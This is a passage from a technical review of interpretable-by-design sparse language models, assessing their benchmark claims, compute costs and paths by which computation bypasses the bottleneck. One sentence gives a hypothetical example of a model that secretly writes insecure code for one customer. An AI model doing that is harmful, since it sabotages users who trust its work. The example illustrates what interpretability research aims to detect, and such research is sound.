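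In Takahashi and colleagues' models, each latent is one coordinate of the hidden state, so there is no dictionary. A TopK rule keeps the 64 largest coordinates after every layer except the last two. The next layer takes the sparse vector directly as input, without a decoder. Each coordinate also keeps its position across layers and throughout training, so researchers can follow one latent as it develops. The disadvantage is that a layer can't have more latents than the hidden state has dimensions, whereas SAEs usually have many times more.

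They trained models based on the Llama architecture on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Imposing full sparsity from the start made training converge less well, so they phase it in. Coordinate $i$ of the layer's output is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ \alpha\, f(x_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU. The factor $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. At $\alpha = 1$ the layer is dense, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is an ordinary TopK layer.

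Takahashi and colleagues write that accuracy on benchmarks remains "largely on par with the baseline". Their own results for 24-layer models don't support this. The table gives them next to the score that random guessing would earn:

| Measure | Guessing | Dense, width 1,024 | TopK, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | TopK, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
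| Perplexity, WikiText | | 15.99 | 25.93 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 25% | 56.3% | 30.5% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 25% | 32.1% | 26.0% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| ARC-challenge (harder science) | 25% | 24.1% | 22.6% | 29.5% | 21.4% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25% | 21.8% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 27.8% |
| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 50% | 48.9% | 49.6% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
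| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | near 0% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 35.1% |

At width 1,024, the dense model scores no better than guessing on ARC-challenge, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, so a sparse model that matches it on those tests is not evidence that sparsity preserves ability. The dense model does have some ability on LAMBADA, ARC-easy and HellaSwag. The sparse model performs about as well on LAMBADA, but it loses most of the dense model's advantage over guessing on ARC-easy and HellaSwag.

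The rise in perplexity corresponds to 0.24 nats at width 1,024 and 0.22 at width 2,048. A dense model with only 8 layers has a slightly lower perplexity than the 24-layer sparse model at either width (14.67 and 11.22).

Perplexity doesn't fully account for the lost accuracy either. The wider sparse model and the narrower dense one have almost the same perplexity on held-out training text, 11.63 and 11.76, but the sparse model scores 33% on ARC-easy and the dense one scores 56%. The sparse model is also much worse on WikiText. The sparse models may generalise less well beyond their training text. There may also be an error in the evaluation, because in one ablation table the model with $k = 128$ has exactly the same six accuracies as the dense model.

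The ablations are still useful for measuring how sparsity affects perplexity. In an 8-layer model of width 1,024, the dense version has a perplexity of 14.67, and TopK with $k = 64$ raises it to 16.13. Keeping 512 coordinates, half of the total, only lowers it to 15.81, so most of the increase seems to come from something other than the number of active latents. One possible cause is the nonlinearity, since ReLU would remove all negative values from the hidden state. The number of dense layers at the end matters more than $k$. With one dense layer instead of two, perplexity is 17.06, and with none it is 19.40.

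Making the model wider recovers much of the lost performance. Doubling the hidden state of the 8-layer sparse model lowers its perplexity to 12.32, below that of the dense model with half the width. At a width of 4,096, the sparse model's perplexity falls to 10.16.

### A wide MLP with eight active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues study the exchange of width for sparsity more systematically, in a much smaller model. Their Sparse Transformer has 5 layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it trains from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Only the MLP is unusual:

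$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

The matrix $V_{\text{in}}$ computes a score for every neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output direction, a column of $V_{\text{out}}$, and the MLP adds a weighted sum of only $K$ of these directions to the residual stream. The MLP has the same form as a transcoder, except that its latents are the model's own neurons and not part of a copy.

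They trained 35 models with different widths and sparsity levels. The width multiplier $M$ is the number of neurons divided by 256 and runs from 1 to 64, while $K$ is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Every thousand steps, they gave new random weights to any neuron that was almost never active. The final validation losses approximately follow

$$L(M, K) = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

Both exponents are negative, so increasing either the total number of neurons or the number of active ones lowers the loss. Keeping the loss constant while reducing $K$ requires raising $M$ in proportion to $K^{-0.015/0.038}$, or about $K^{-0.4}$. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires about $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$ times the width.

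The formula explains 94% of the variation in loss, but its error can be large compared with the effect of sparsity. For the model that Korznikov and colleagues chose for further study, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, it predicts a loss of 1.44, and the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the predicted effect of going from 64 active neurons to 8 at this width, which is about 0.044. All 35 models also share one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

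The 2.3 figure is for one sparse model relative to another, and the overhead is larger relative to a dense model. The chosen model has 8,192 neurons per MLP, while a dense model with 1,024 reaches the same loss, so the sparse MLPs need eight times as many parameters. Widening them further also has diminishing returns. The share of dead neurons (those that are almost never active) rises from 3.5% in the chosen model to 23% at twice the width.

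In return, researchers know exactly which directions the MLP combines, which makes the model a good test of post-hoc methods. Korznikov and colleagues fitted an SAE to the output of the middle MLP, with the correct number of latents and the correct $K$. The highest cosine similarity between each true output direction and any direction the SAE had learned averaged 0.465, where 1 would be perfect recovery. A transcoder, which has to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. These are ideal conditions for an SAE, because the vector it decomposes is a sparse sum of fixed directions. The SAE reconstructed that vector with under 4% error, but it mostly used different directions from the model's. The result comes from one layer of a tiny model, but it held for two other values of $K$ and two other kinds of SAE.

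Korznikov and colleagues hope the approach will scale, and they point to mixture-of-experts models, which have very wide MLPs but run only a few blocks of neurons (the experts) on each token. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the Sparse Transformer, because a mixture-of-experts model saves work by not computing most of its neurons, while the Sparse Transformer has to score all 8,192 to find the top 8.

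### Directions computed from an index

A sparse layer with a learned dictionary has to store every direction, load it from memory and compare it with the input. Putting such a layer with 32,768 latents before each of the 24 MLPs in Mack and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model would enlarge the model to 4.5 billion parameters, and each training token would take over three times as long as in the dense model. Their ParityTransformer instead computes each direction from the latent's index number when needed, so it stores no dictionary.

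In an invented example with four dimensions, each latent has a three-bit index, and each dimension has a fixed mask that selects some of those bits. The latent's direction gets a plus sign in that dimension if the selected bits contain an even number of ones, and a minus sign if the number is odd. The model is named after this even-or-odd property, called parity.

| Dimension | Mask | Index 5 (101) | Index 3 (011) | Index 6 (110) |
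|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | − | − | + |
| 2 | 011 | − | + | − |
| 3 | 101 | + | − | − |
| 4 | 111 | + | + | + |

Dividing every entry by $\sqrt{d}$, here 2, gives each direction a length of 1. In general,

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathcal{R}\big(M\,\text{bits}(i)\big)$$

where the rows of $M$ are the masks, the multiplication counts ones modulo 2, and $\mathcal{R}$ turns 0 into +1 and 1 into −1. For a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, $M$ has 2,048 rows of 22 bits and fits in the fastest memory on the chip.

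The directions have to be nearly at right angles, or the latents would interfere with each other. The table also illustrates how Mack and colleagues ensure this. Multiplying the signs of index 5 and index 3 row by row gives +, −, −, +, which is the column for index 6, because the bits of 6 mark where those of 5 and 3 differ. The dot product of any two directions therefore depends only on how evenly a third sign pattern is split between plus and minus. Index 6 has two of each, so directions 5 and 3 are exactly at right angles.

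What remains is to find masks for which every sign pattern is almost evenly split, apart from the all-plus pattern of index 0. Random masks would probably work. Mack and colleagues instead use a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to them, because it comes with a proof. A theorem from number theory, the Weil bound, limits the difference between the numbers of plus and minus signs to $2\sqrt{d}$ over all dimensions but one. The last dimension always has a plus sign and adds 1. Dividing by $d$ gives the largest possible dot product between two different latents:

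$$|\tilde\phi_i \cdot \tilde\phi_j| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d} \qquad (i \ne j)$$

The bound is about 0.06 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.045 for 2,048, and it holds for up to $d^2$ such directions. The first $d$ latents use the coordinate axes instead. Each axis has a dot product of exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any sign pattern, which is within the bound.

The bound limits the overlap between any two latents, but 48 latents are active at once. If all were equally strong and every overlap were as large as the bound allows, the interference on one latent would be about $47 \times 0.045 \approx 2.1$ times its own strength. With overlaps of random sign and typical size, it would be nearer 0.15 times. The theorem therefore rules out near-duplicate latents without guaranteeing that each active latent can be read cleanly from the combined vector.

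### Searching for latents from the top down

Even when directions take little compute to calculate, the model still has to choose among tens of thousands of them. The ParityTransformer searches in levels. At the first level, the latents are the coordinates of the residual stream, so their scores need no calculation, and the encoder keeps the 16 with the largest absolute values. Each of these has a fixed set of child latents at the second level, and the encoder scores only those children and keeps the best 32. In a version with a third level, it scores at most about 13,300 of 131,072 latents for each token.

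The sign patterns also speed this up. A child's direction is its parent's direction with some signs flipped, and the same fixed flips apply to every parent, so a single matrix multiplication can score all the children.

Because of the search, a latent below the first level can be active only if one of its parents is. If it is zero, the input may contain little of its direction, or the encoder may never have scored it. The MLP receives a zero either way, so the guarantee is unaffected. But someone who takes the zero to mean "this property is absent from the text" could be wrong even if the latent's label is right.

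In early experiments, up to 90% of the latents became permanently inactive. Mack and colleagues fixed this by standardising the scores, subtracting each latent's running average and dividing by its running standard deviation, so that selection depends on how unusual a score is for that latent. The decoder then adds up the chosen directions, weighted by these standardised scores, and rescales the sum to the length of the original input. Positive and negative scores for the same latent mostly go with unrelated subjects, so Mack and colleagues count them as two latents when interpreting the model.

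The training objective is next-token prediction plus two optional terms, one that rewards latents for varying in strength when they are active and one that penalises reconstruction error. Together, these terms raise the 1.3B model's loss from 2.808 to 2.842.

### The price of the ParityTransformer

Mack and colleagues report the price as extra training and not as lost performance. They trained ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens of educational web text and measured how much training a dense model of the same shape needs to reach a loss within 1%. They put the overall cost of the 1.3B model at 8 to 14 times that of a dense one. Their measurements suggest that this range actually spans the two sizes they trained:

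| Size | Tokens needed, relative to dense | Time per token, relative to dense | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 9.4 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 1.3B | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8.2 |

The overhead seems to shrink with scale, though two sizes are little evidence for a trend, and the dense baselines' learning-rate schedules differ. The learning rate should normally fall to near zero by the end of training. Mack and colleagues planned the large dense model's schedule for the 3 billion tokens it was trained on, but stopped the small dense model after 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion. With a schedule planned for its actual length, the small model would probably have needed even fewer tokens, and the overhead at 200M would be higher than 9.4. The schedule can change the overhead a lot. A large dense model on a schedule for 26 billion tokens needed 6.82 billion to get within 1% of the ParityTransformer's loss,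 which would put the token overhead at only 2.9.

Three billion tokens is also very little training for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the comparison covers only the early part of a dense model's training. The overhead at the losses useful models reach is unknown. The finding that the bottleneck "imposes no obvious ceiling in capabilities" has the same limitation.

Benchmark scores track the loss much more closely than in the TopK language models. The 1.3B ParityTransformer scores 38.5% on HellaSwag and 31.1% on LAMBADA, compared with 37.0% and 29.3% for the dense model. The version with the two additional training terms, which Mack and colleagues use for most of their interpretability experiments, scores only 26.4% on LAMBADA.

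### Sparse connections instead of sparse activations

Weight-sparse transformers are an alternative in which most connections between neurons don't exist, though they take more compute. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes this from activation sparsity, where each latent is active only occasionally but can still influence every neuron in the next layer. Sparse weights address a weakness of the formal guarantee, which allows the computation after the latents to be as complicated as in any other model.

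Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. On simple coding tasks, the part of the model needed for the task was about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss.

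Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and they conclude that the method will not produce a frontier model. Chips are fast at multiplying full matrices but gain little from scattered zeros, and many neurons stop activating during training.

By these estimates, the ParityTransformer therefore needs 10 to 100 times less compute than weight-sparse models. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different data, model sizes and definitions of equal ability. The gap is probably wider when running the trained models. The estimate for weight-sparse models covers both training and running them, whereas most of the ParityTransformer's overhead comes from additional training tokens. The ParityTransformer versions that Mack and colleagues timed were 1.2 to 2.1 times slower per token.

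Weight sparsity has greater drawbacks, but it can make single connections explainable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. However, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that even with sparse weights, concepts in more complex tasks were often spread over several units that also did other work. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found evidence that the small circuits extracted from these models don't match what the full models compute.

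### What training leaves undecided

The designers of all these models decide in advance how many latents there are, how many can be active, and which later computation uses them. The training objectives reward correct predictions and, in some versions, good reconstruction or varied activity, but none refers to a human concept. In the ParityTransformer, arithmetic on index numbers fixes even the directions before training, so a latent can acquire a meaning only from how the rest of the model learns to use it. Mack and colleagues work from the hypothesis that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will end up with interpretable meanings if a model has to compute through it sparsely.

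Korznikov and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe their model as a source of ground truth. By construction, each MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors, but they had to test whether the eight neurons stand for anything a person would recognise.

The artificial machine with 100 states is a good place to see the difference, because the researchers know everything the model could usefully represent. Tamkin and colleagues found some codes that were active on exactly one state, as one would hope. Other codes had no pattern they could discern, and others were active on all states beginning with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53. Those states have nothing else in common, since the machine's transitions are random. "Begins with 5" would accurately describe when such a code is active, but Tamkin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model uses the code as a step towards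 identifying the state or doesn't use it at all.

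## Paths by which computation goes around the bottleneck

The guarantee $f(t) = g(e(t))$ assumes that the text can affect the output only through the latents. Whether this holds depends on how the model's parts are connected, so one can check it on a diagram of the architecture without running experiments.

### The graph criterion

Draw every vector that the model computes, at every token position, as a node, and draw an arrow from each vector to every vector that the model computes from it. The graph starts at the tokens of the text and ends at the logits for the next token. Then delete the latents. If no path still leads from a token to the logits, the latents form a *cut*, and the guarantee covers the whole model. Any path that remains is a bypass, and the model is then

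$$f(t) = g\big(z(t),\, u(t)\big)$$

where $u(t)$ is whatever reaches the output along the remaining paths, so equal latents no longer guarantee equal outputs. The guarantee still holds for any component that reads only latents, but not for the model around it. Weights and biases don't count as paths, since they are the same for every text.

The bottleneck has to cover every token position, because attention can read the residual stream of any earlier token. If a sparse layer compresses only the last token's stream at layer 6, the other tokens' streams pass through uncompressed, and an attention head in layer 7 can copy their contents to the last token.

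Most bypasses exist because of the residual stream. Information already in the stream can bypass a sparse layer placed on the input or output of one component. A single sparse layer can be a cut only if the whole stream passes through it. Sparse layers at several depths can form a cut together even if none of them does alone.

### Which designs leave a path open

The criterion gives different answers for the designs in the previous section, and even for different versions of the codebook model:

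| Design | Path that avoids the latents | What the latents cover |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks on MLPs only | Attention, at every layer | Each MLP's output |
| Codebooks on attention heads only | The current token's embedding | Everything a position receives from other tokens |
| Codebooks on both | The current token's embedding | The same, and each MLP's output |
| ParityTransformer | Attention, at every layer | Each MLP's input, apart from its length |
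| Sparse Transformer | Attention, at every layer | Each MLP's output |
| TopK language model | None | The whole model |

Tamkin and colleagues position their codebooks so that the residual stream itself stays intact, which makes deep networks easier to train. After $L$ layers, the stream at one token position is

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the current token (the vector that the model looks up for it), $a^{(l)}$ is what attention adds in layer $l$, and $m^{(l)}$ is what the MLP adds. A codebook on one component replaces one term of this sum and leaves the others as they were.

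If only the MLPs have codebooks, every MLP output $m^{(l)}$ is a sum of codes, but the attention outputs are ordinary dense vectors. An attention head can read another token's residual stream, which still contains that token's embedding, and write the result into the current token's stream. Every token in the text therefore has a path to the output that doesn't pass through a code.

Putting codebooks on the attention heads leaves far fewer paths around the bottleneck, even if the MLPs still write dense vectors. An MLP works on each position separately, so attention is the only way information can move between tokens, and everything it adds is now a sum of codes. The residual stream at each position starts with only the current token's embedding. Each layer adds attention codes and an MLP output computed from what is already in the stream. The prediction is therefore a function of the current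 token and the attention codes at its position. Two texts that end in the same token and have the same codes there, at every layer, must get the same prediction.

Adding codebooks to the MLPs as well still leaves one path open, because the embedding goes straight into the stream. This path is fairly harmless, since the current token is known. The added codebooks also make the stream much easier to describe, as the embedding plus a sum of vectors from known lists.

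However, this cut consists of the codes from all layers together. The codes of layer 12 alone are not a cut, because the results of layers 1 to 11 bypass them in the residual stream. In the 410M model with 8 codes per head, the full cut has $24 \times 16 \times 8 = 3{,}072$ active codes at the last token, so an explanation that cites a handful of them leaves out most of the cut. The bottleneck is also looser than it looks at one layer, since the attention codes of all 24 layers together can convey 34,944 bits per token, more than twice what a dense activation vector holds.

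### Attention in the ParityTransformer

Mack and colleagues write that there is "no hidden channel" by which anything outside the latents could influence the MLP. This is correct for the MLP, except for a small amount of information in the original vector's length. The decoder restores that length, a single number that the latents don't determine, and the MLP receives it. If the model normalises the vector before the bottleneck, the length hardly varies and can carry very little information.

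A sparse bottleneck in the MLPs doesn't capture all of the model's computation. Attention heads read the residual stream directly and write their results back to it, so a path that uses only attention can affect the logits without passing through the bottleneck. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers without MLPs and found that two attention layers are enough to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

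Mack and colleagues deliberately let attention bypass the bottleneck. In early experiments, models with the bottleneck before attention reached a similar validation loss but were qualitatively less interpretable. They think an MLP behaves like a much wider network with few active units, which suits a sparse layer, while the right way to decompose attention is less clear. If so, closing the bypass may reduce the interpretability that the bottleneck was meant to provide.

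One of their preliminary measurements suggests how much a single bottleneck misses. They compared prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The mechanic said that", which lead the model to expect different pronouns. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced one MLP's output, at every token position, with its output on the other prompt. They measured how far this moved the logit difference between the two pronouns, where 0 is no change and 1 is a full shift to the other prompt's value. The most influential MLP in the ParityTransformer scored 0.15, while one early MLP in the dense baseline scored 0.94.

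Most of the effect in the ParityTransformer doesn't depend on any one MLP. Some of it may still pass through latents, because the other 23 MLPs have them too. Measuring how much does in total would require swapping the latents of all 24 layers at once. In another task, the model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". A single attention layer scored 0.42 on this task. The input to that layer passes through no bottleneck, although earlier MLPs may have contributed to it.

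Mack and colleagues' latent-editing experiments don't measure the bypass, because the procedure removes part of it. After editing the latents, the researchers overwrite the entire residual stream at the last token with a vector decoded from them, which removes any information that bypassed the bottleneck at that position. The residual streams at the other tokens, including "nurse", keep their original contents, and later attention layers can still read them.

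### Circuits in the Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues also leave attention unconstrained, which affects how to interpret the small circuits they found. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. They searched for a small set of MLP neurons that could reproduce this prediction. With 11 neurons active and all other MLP neurons set to zero, "eat" keeps 95% of its original probability. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, and 14 of them reached 95% with at most 50 neurons (median 12).

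All 40 attention heads kept running in these tests, so the circuit is the 11 neurons plus all of the model's attention. When Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse and zeroed only the 11 neurons, "eat" kept a fifth of its probability. That remainder could come from the other neurons, from attention, or from both. Zeroing every MLP neuron would separate them by showing how much attention can predict alone. We can attribute only the improvement over that baseline to the 11 neurons.

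### Dense layers at the end of a TopK model

The TopK language models are the only ones in the table where every path from input to output passes through a single sparse layer. In the 24-layer models of Takahashi and colleagues, layer 23 receives only the 64 coordinates that layer 22 kept at each position.

The last two layers are dense, but they are not a bypass, because everything from the text must go through layer 22 to reach them. They do, however, put two complete layers of attention and MLP between the last sparse latents and the prediction, and the coordinates inside those layers are hard to label. Takahashi and colleagues measured token entropy, a measure of how evenly each coordinate's activation is distributed over the vocabulary. It stays at about 6 to 7 throughout the sparse layers, compared with mostly 8 to 9.5 in the dense baseline, and rises sharply in the final two layers.

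### Measuring what the bypass carries

A diagram shows which paths exist, but not how much the model uses them. To measure that, an experimenter needs two texts that produce different outputs, a recipient and a donor. The experimenter runs the model on the recipient but replaces its latents with the donor's, holding everything else at its recipient values. The change in the output is the effect of the latents. Keeping the recipient's latents and replacing everything else with the donor's values gives the effect of the bypass.

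A toy model makes this concrete. Let the output be

$$y = z + 2r$$

where $z$ is a latent, $r$ is a bypass, and both copy the same input bit. Changing the bit from 0 to 1 raises $y$ from 0 to 3. Swapping only the latent raises it to 1, and swapping only the bypass raises it to 2. The latent therefore carries 1 of the total effect of 3.

To someone who only observes this model running, the latent $z$ seems to contribute 3, because $y$ is exactly $3z$ on every input. An intervention gives the correct contribution, 1, but reveals the bypass only if someone compares that number with the total. The explanation "$z$ contributes 1" satisfies agreement, since setting $z$ to zero lowers $y$ by 1, but it lacks coverage.

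The two effects don't always add up to the total. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, use an identity that includes the difference. Let $m_{ij}$ be the output, with $i = 1$ if the latents come from the donor and $j = 1$ if everything else does. Then

$$m_{11} - m_{00} = (m_{10} - m_{00}) + (m_{01} - m_{00}) + (m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00})$$

The last bracket is the interaction. It is zero in the toy model, but other ways of combining $z$ and $r$ give other results:

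| Output | Swap latent only | Swap bypass only | Swap both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z + 2r$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| $z \times r$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the larger of $z$ and $r$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When the output is $z \times r$, neither swap alone changes it, even though it depends entirely on both values. If the output is instead the larger of the two, either value alone is enough to produce it. With both at 1, setting the latent to zero leaves the output at 1, so the latent looks irrelevant even though it would be sufficient by itself.

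In a model with sparse layers at many depths, swapping the latents of one layer changes the stream, and later layers then compute new latents from it. The experimenter can let this happen and measure all the effects of the swap, or also override the later latents and measure what all the latents carry together. These two procedures can give very different results.

### Swapping codes in the finite-state model

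Tamkin and colleagues found such a difference in their four-layer model of TokFSM, the dataset from the artificial machine with 100 states. The model reads each state as two digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes six tokens. Each layer has one codebook for each of its four attention heads and one for its MLP, and each codebook has one active code. By the graph criterion, the prediction at any position depends only on the current digit and 20 codes.

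They first looked at when each code was active, and found two useful families in the last three of the four MLPs. A *state code* is active on the second digit of a particular state. One of them is active on the 0 of state 40. A *state-plus-digit code* is active on a particular digit that follows a particular state, and the machine allows 686 combinations of state and digit.

To test whether the model uses these codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with the code for a different state, the target state, and ran the rest of the model. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, to compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those the model normally gives after the target state. They scaled the divergence so that its value before any swap was 1, and averaged it over 500 random transitions.

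When Tamkin and colleagues swapped the state codes in the MLP layers together, the prediction moved almost entirely to the target state. Swapping state-plus-digit codes made it nearly identical to the target's. Swapping the code in just one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, as did swapping the codes in all the attention layers. They conclude that the model stores this information mainly across several MLP layers.

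This is good evidence that the codes have a causal role as a group, but an explanation that cites only one code can lead readers to overestimate that code's effect. If a code in one MLP is labeled "state 40", replacing it with the code for state 51 usually leaves the prediction much closer to the original than to what the model would predict from state 51. The label is still correct, but the other MLPs also represent the state, and their codes affect the output without passing through the swapped one.

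The weak effect of the attention codes is more surprising, because the first digit of a state can reach the position of the second only through attention. The open path through the embedding may partly explain it. Suppose the model is at the 0 of state 40 and the target is 51. New attention codes can indicate that the first digit was a 5, but the embedding of the current token is still that of a 0. The model could then predict as if it were in state 50, whose successors are unrelated to those of 51. Such a swap would look weak on this measure even if attention supplied the first digit every time.

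The state codes appear only from the second MLP onwards because attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer. The first MLP therefore computes from the stream before attention has added anything, so its input contains information about only the current digit. This is probably why its codebook ended up using just 11 codes.

### A bypass added on purpose

Researchers can see all the routes in the codebook model, and He and Wu tested what happens when they can't. They study a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes share information through a common workspace. Their 6.9-million-parameter model has four modules that can communicate only through such a workspace. The workspace is not a sparse layer, but it raises the same question of whether the computation depends on the channel built for it.

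The model answers questions such as "Where is the football?" One module has records of who holds each object, and another has records of where each person is. For example, suppose that Jeff holds the football in the original input, where the location records put Jeff in the room and Bill in the hospital. In the donor input, the football is with Bill, whose recorded location is the kitchen. An experiment by He and Wu inserts the first module's message from the donor run into the original run. If the receiving module does not use the message, the model answers "room". If the message already contains the donor's answer, the model answers "kitchen". If the receiving module takes the name Bill from the message and looks up his location in its own records, the model answers "hospital". In the four main models, the answer was of the "hospital" kind in 97% of cases.

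They then added a second route, through which each of the two modules passes a linear transformation of its state directly to the other. They trained two models with this route starting at zero, so that the models could learn whether to use it. Neither model used it to any meaningful extent, and no measure of its use exceeded 5 cases out of 512.

To force the issue, they trained two more models with the workspace switched off on a random half of the training examples. These models did use both routes. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 512 when He and Wu interfered with one route or both, either by setting the signal to zero or by replacing it with the signal from another input:

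| Intervention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Workspace from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Second route set to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Second route from another input | 240 | 304 |
| Both set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Both from another input | 109 | 124 |

With both the workspace and the second route switched off, the model loses more than 200 correct answers, but with only the workspace switched off, it loses just 22 or 6. The two therefore largely back each other up, as in the toy model that outputs the larger of $z$ and $r$. Someone who didn't know about the second route and switched off only the workspace would conclude that the model barely needs the workspace. Switching off only the second route would suggest the same about that route.

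Replacing the workspace's message with one from another input harms performance much more than setting the workspace to zero. The models were trained to work without the workspace, but a wrong message still causes errors. This complicates the validity condition, which requires edits of a kind that the model was trained to handle. Setting the workspace to zero meets that condition as well as any edit could, but it tests whether the model needs the workspace, not whether the model uses it.

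Inserting donor messages did detect the use. Inserting one message into the workspace moved 76 and 134 answers to the "hospital" kind, while random noise of the same size moved only 3 and 2. Inserting all three of the source module's messages moved 158 and 211, and inserting a donor signal into the second route alone moved 171 and 123. Each route therefore carries a substantial part of the information, and only separate swaps could reveal the division. He and Wu's other test, which located where the receiver takes in the information, gave the same result for both routes because both act through the same memory lookup.

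Pretrained models have routes like this without anyone adding them. He and Wu asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, who owned an object, then gave it a table of names and locker codes and asked for the code of the person it had just named. Replacing the internal representation of that name with one from another example raised the number of answers that combined the other example's name with the original table from 12 to 71 out of 128, so the model was using this representation. But when they replaced it with average values throughout the attention layers, the model still got 69 answers right, compared with 100 before, presumably because it could go back to the original facts in the text.

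A bypass can also take over completely. He and Wu built another workspace model in which one module could read all the records and the output could draw on that module directly. Two such models answered every test question. Setting the workspace's broadcast to the modules to zero, or replacing it with a donor's broadcast, changed none of 2,048 answers, because the one module chained the lookups internally. A diagram of this model would still show a shared channel, limited capacity and specialised modules, even though the content of the broadcast did not affect the answers.

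### When a complete cut explains little

It is easiest to close every bypass at a model's input and output. Each input token is one entry in a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000, so the input is already a sparse layer, with exactly one active latent per position and a correct label on every latent. The whole model computes from it. The output could also be a sparse layer with no bypass, with one latent for each possible next token. The explanation "the model wrote 'plays' because the latent for 'plays' was active" could then satisfy all five of Madsen and colleagues' conditions and still be uninformative.

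A bottleneck shortly before the output is only a little better. In the earlier example of a model that writes secure code for one customer and insecure code for another, the latents are guaranteed to differ between the two cases, but by that depth the difference might just be a latent for "call the unsafe function". The step from the customer's name to the choice of function happened in earlier layers, which have no labelled latents.

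He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture, in which the module that sends the message could read both sets of records. For one model, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the sender could work out the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both did badly without the workspace. In the model trained with scrambled records, a donor message produced the donor's final answer in 511 of 512 cases, so the channel carried a finished answer. In the other model, a donor message produced the combined answer in all 512 cases, so the channel carried a fact that the receiver still had to use. Scrambling the records in just a quarter of the composition examples made four further models send mostly finished answers.

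Bottlenecks at several depths make it harder for much of the computation to go unobserved. In the deepest models of Takahashi and colleagues, each of the first 22 layers ends in a bottleneck, so an explanation can go from one layer's latents to the next with only one layer of computation in between. That layer can still be complicated, because its attention can draw on 64 active coordinates at each of up to 1,024 token positions. A single latent at the end of a long text may therefore depend on as many as 65,536 nonzero values from the layer before.

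## Remainder terms that make a decomposition exact

A bypass can be inside the bottleneck itself rather than in a separate component such as attention. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has this kind of bypass because its bottleneck passes on the remainder term along with the latents. This allows Guide Labs to split each logit exactly into contributions from the latents and from the remainder. But the split would be just as exact if the latents were useless, so its exactness is not evidence that the latents matter.

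### Three parts of a hidden state

Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one at a time. Guide Labs puts a concept module between the last hidden state $h$ at each position and the matrix $W$ that produces the logits.

Two small networks in this module read $h$. One computes activations for about 33,000 labelled latents, whose labels Guide Labs fixed before training. The other does so for roughly three times as many discovered latents, which acquire a meaning only during training. (Madsen and colleagues call the two groups known and unknown concepts.) Every latent has a direction, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and an activation between 0 and 1. Each group adds up to one vector:

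$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The module subtracts both vectors from the hidden state to get the remainder $\varepsilon$, then adds all three together and passes the sum to $W$:

$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}, \qquad \bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $\bar{h} = h$. In the finished model, $W$ therefore receives exactly the vector it would have received without the module. Since $W$ is linear, the logit for token $y$ is the sum of three terms:

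$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

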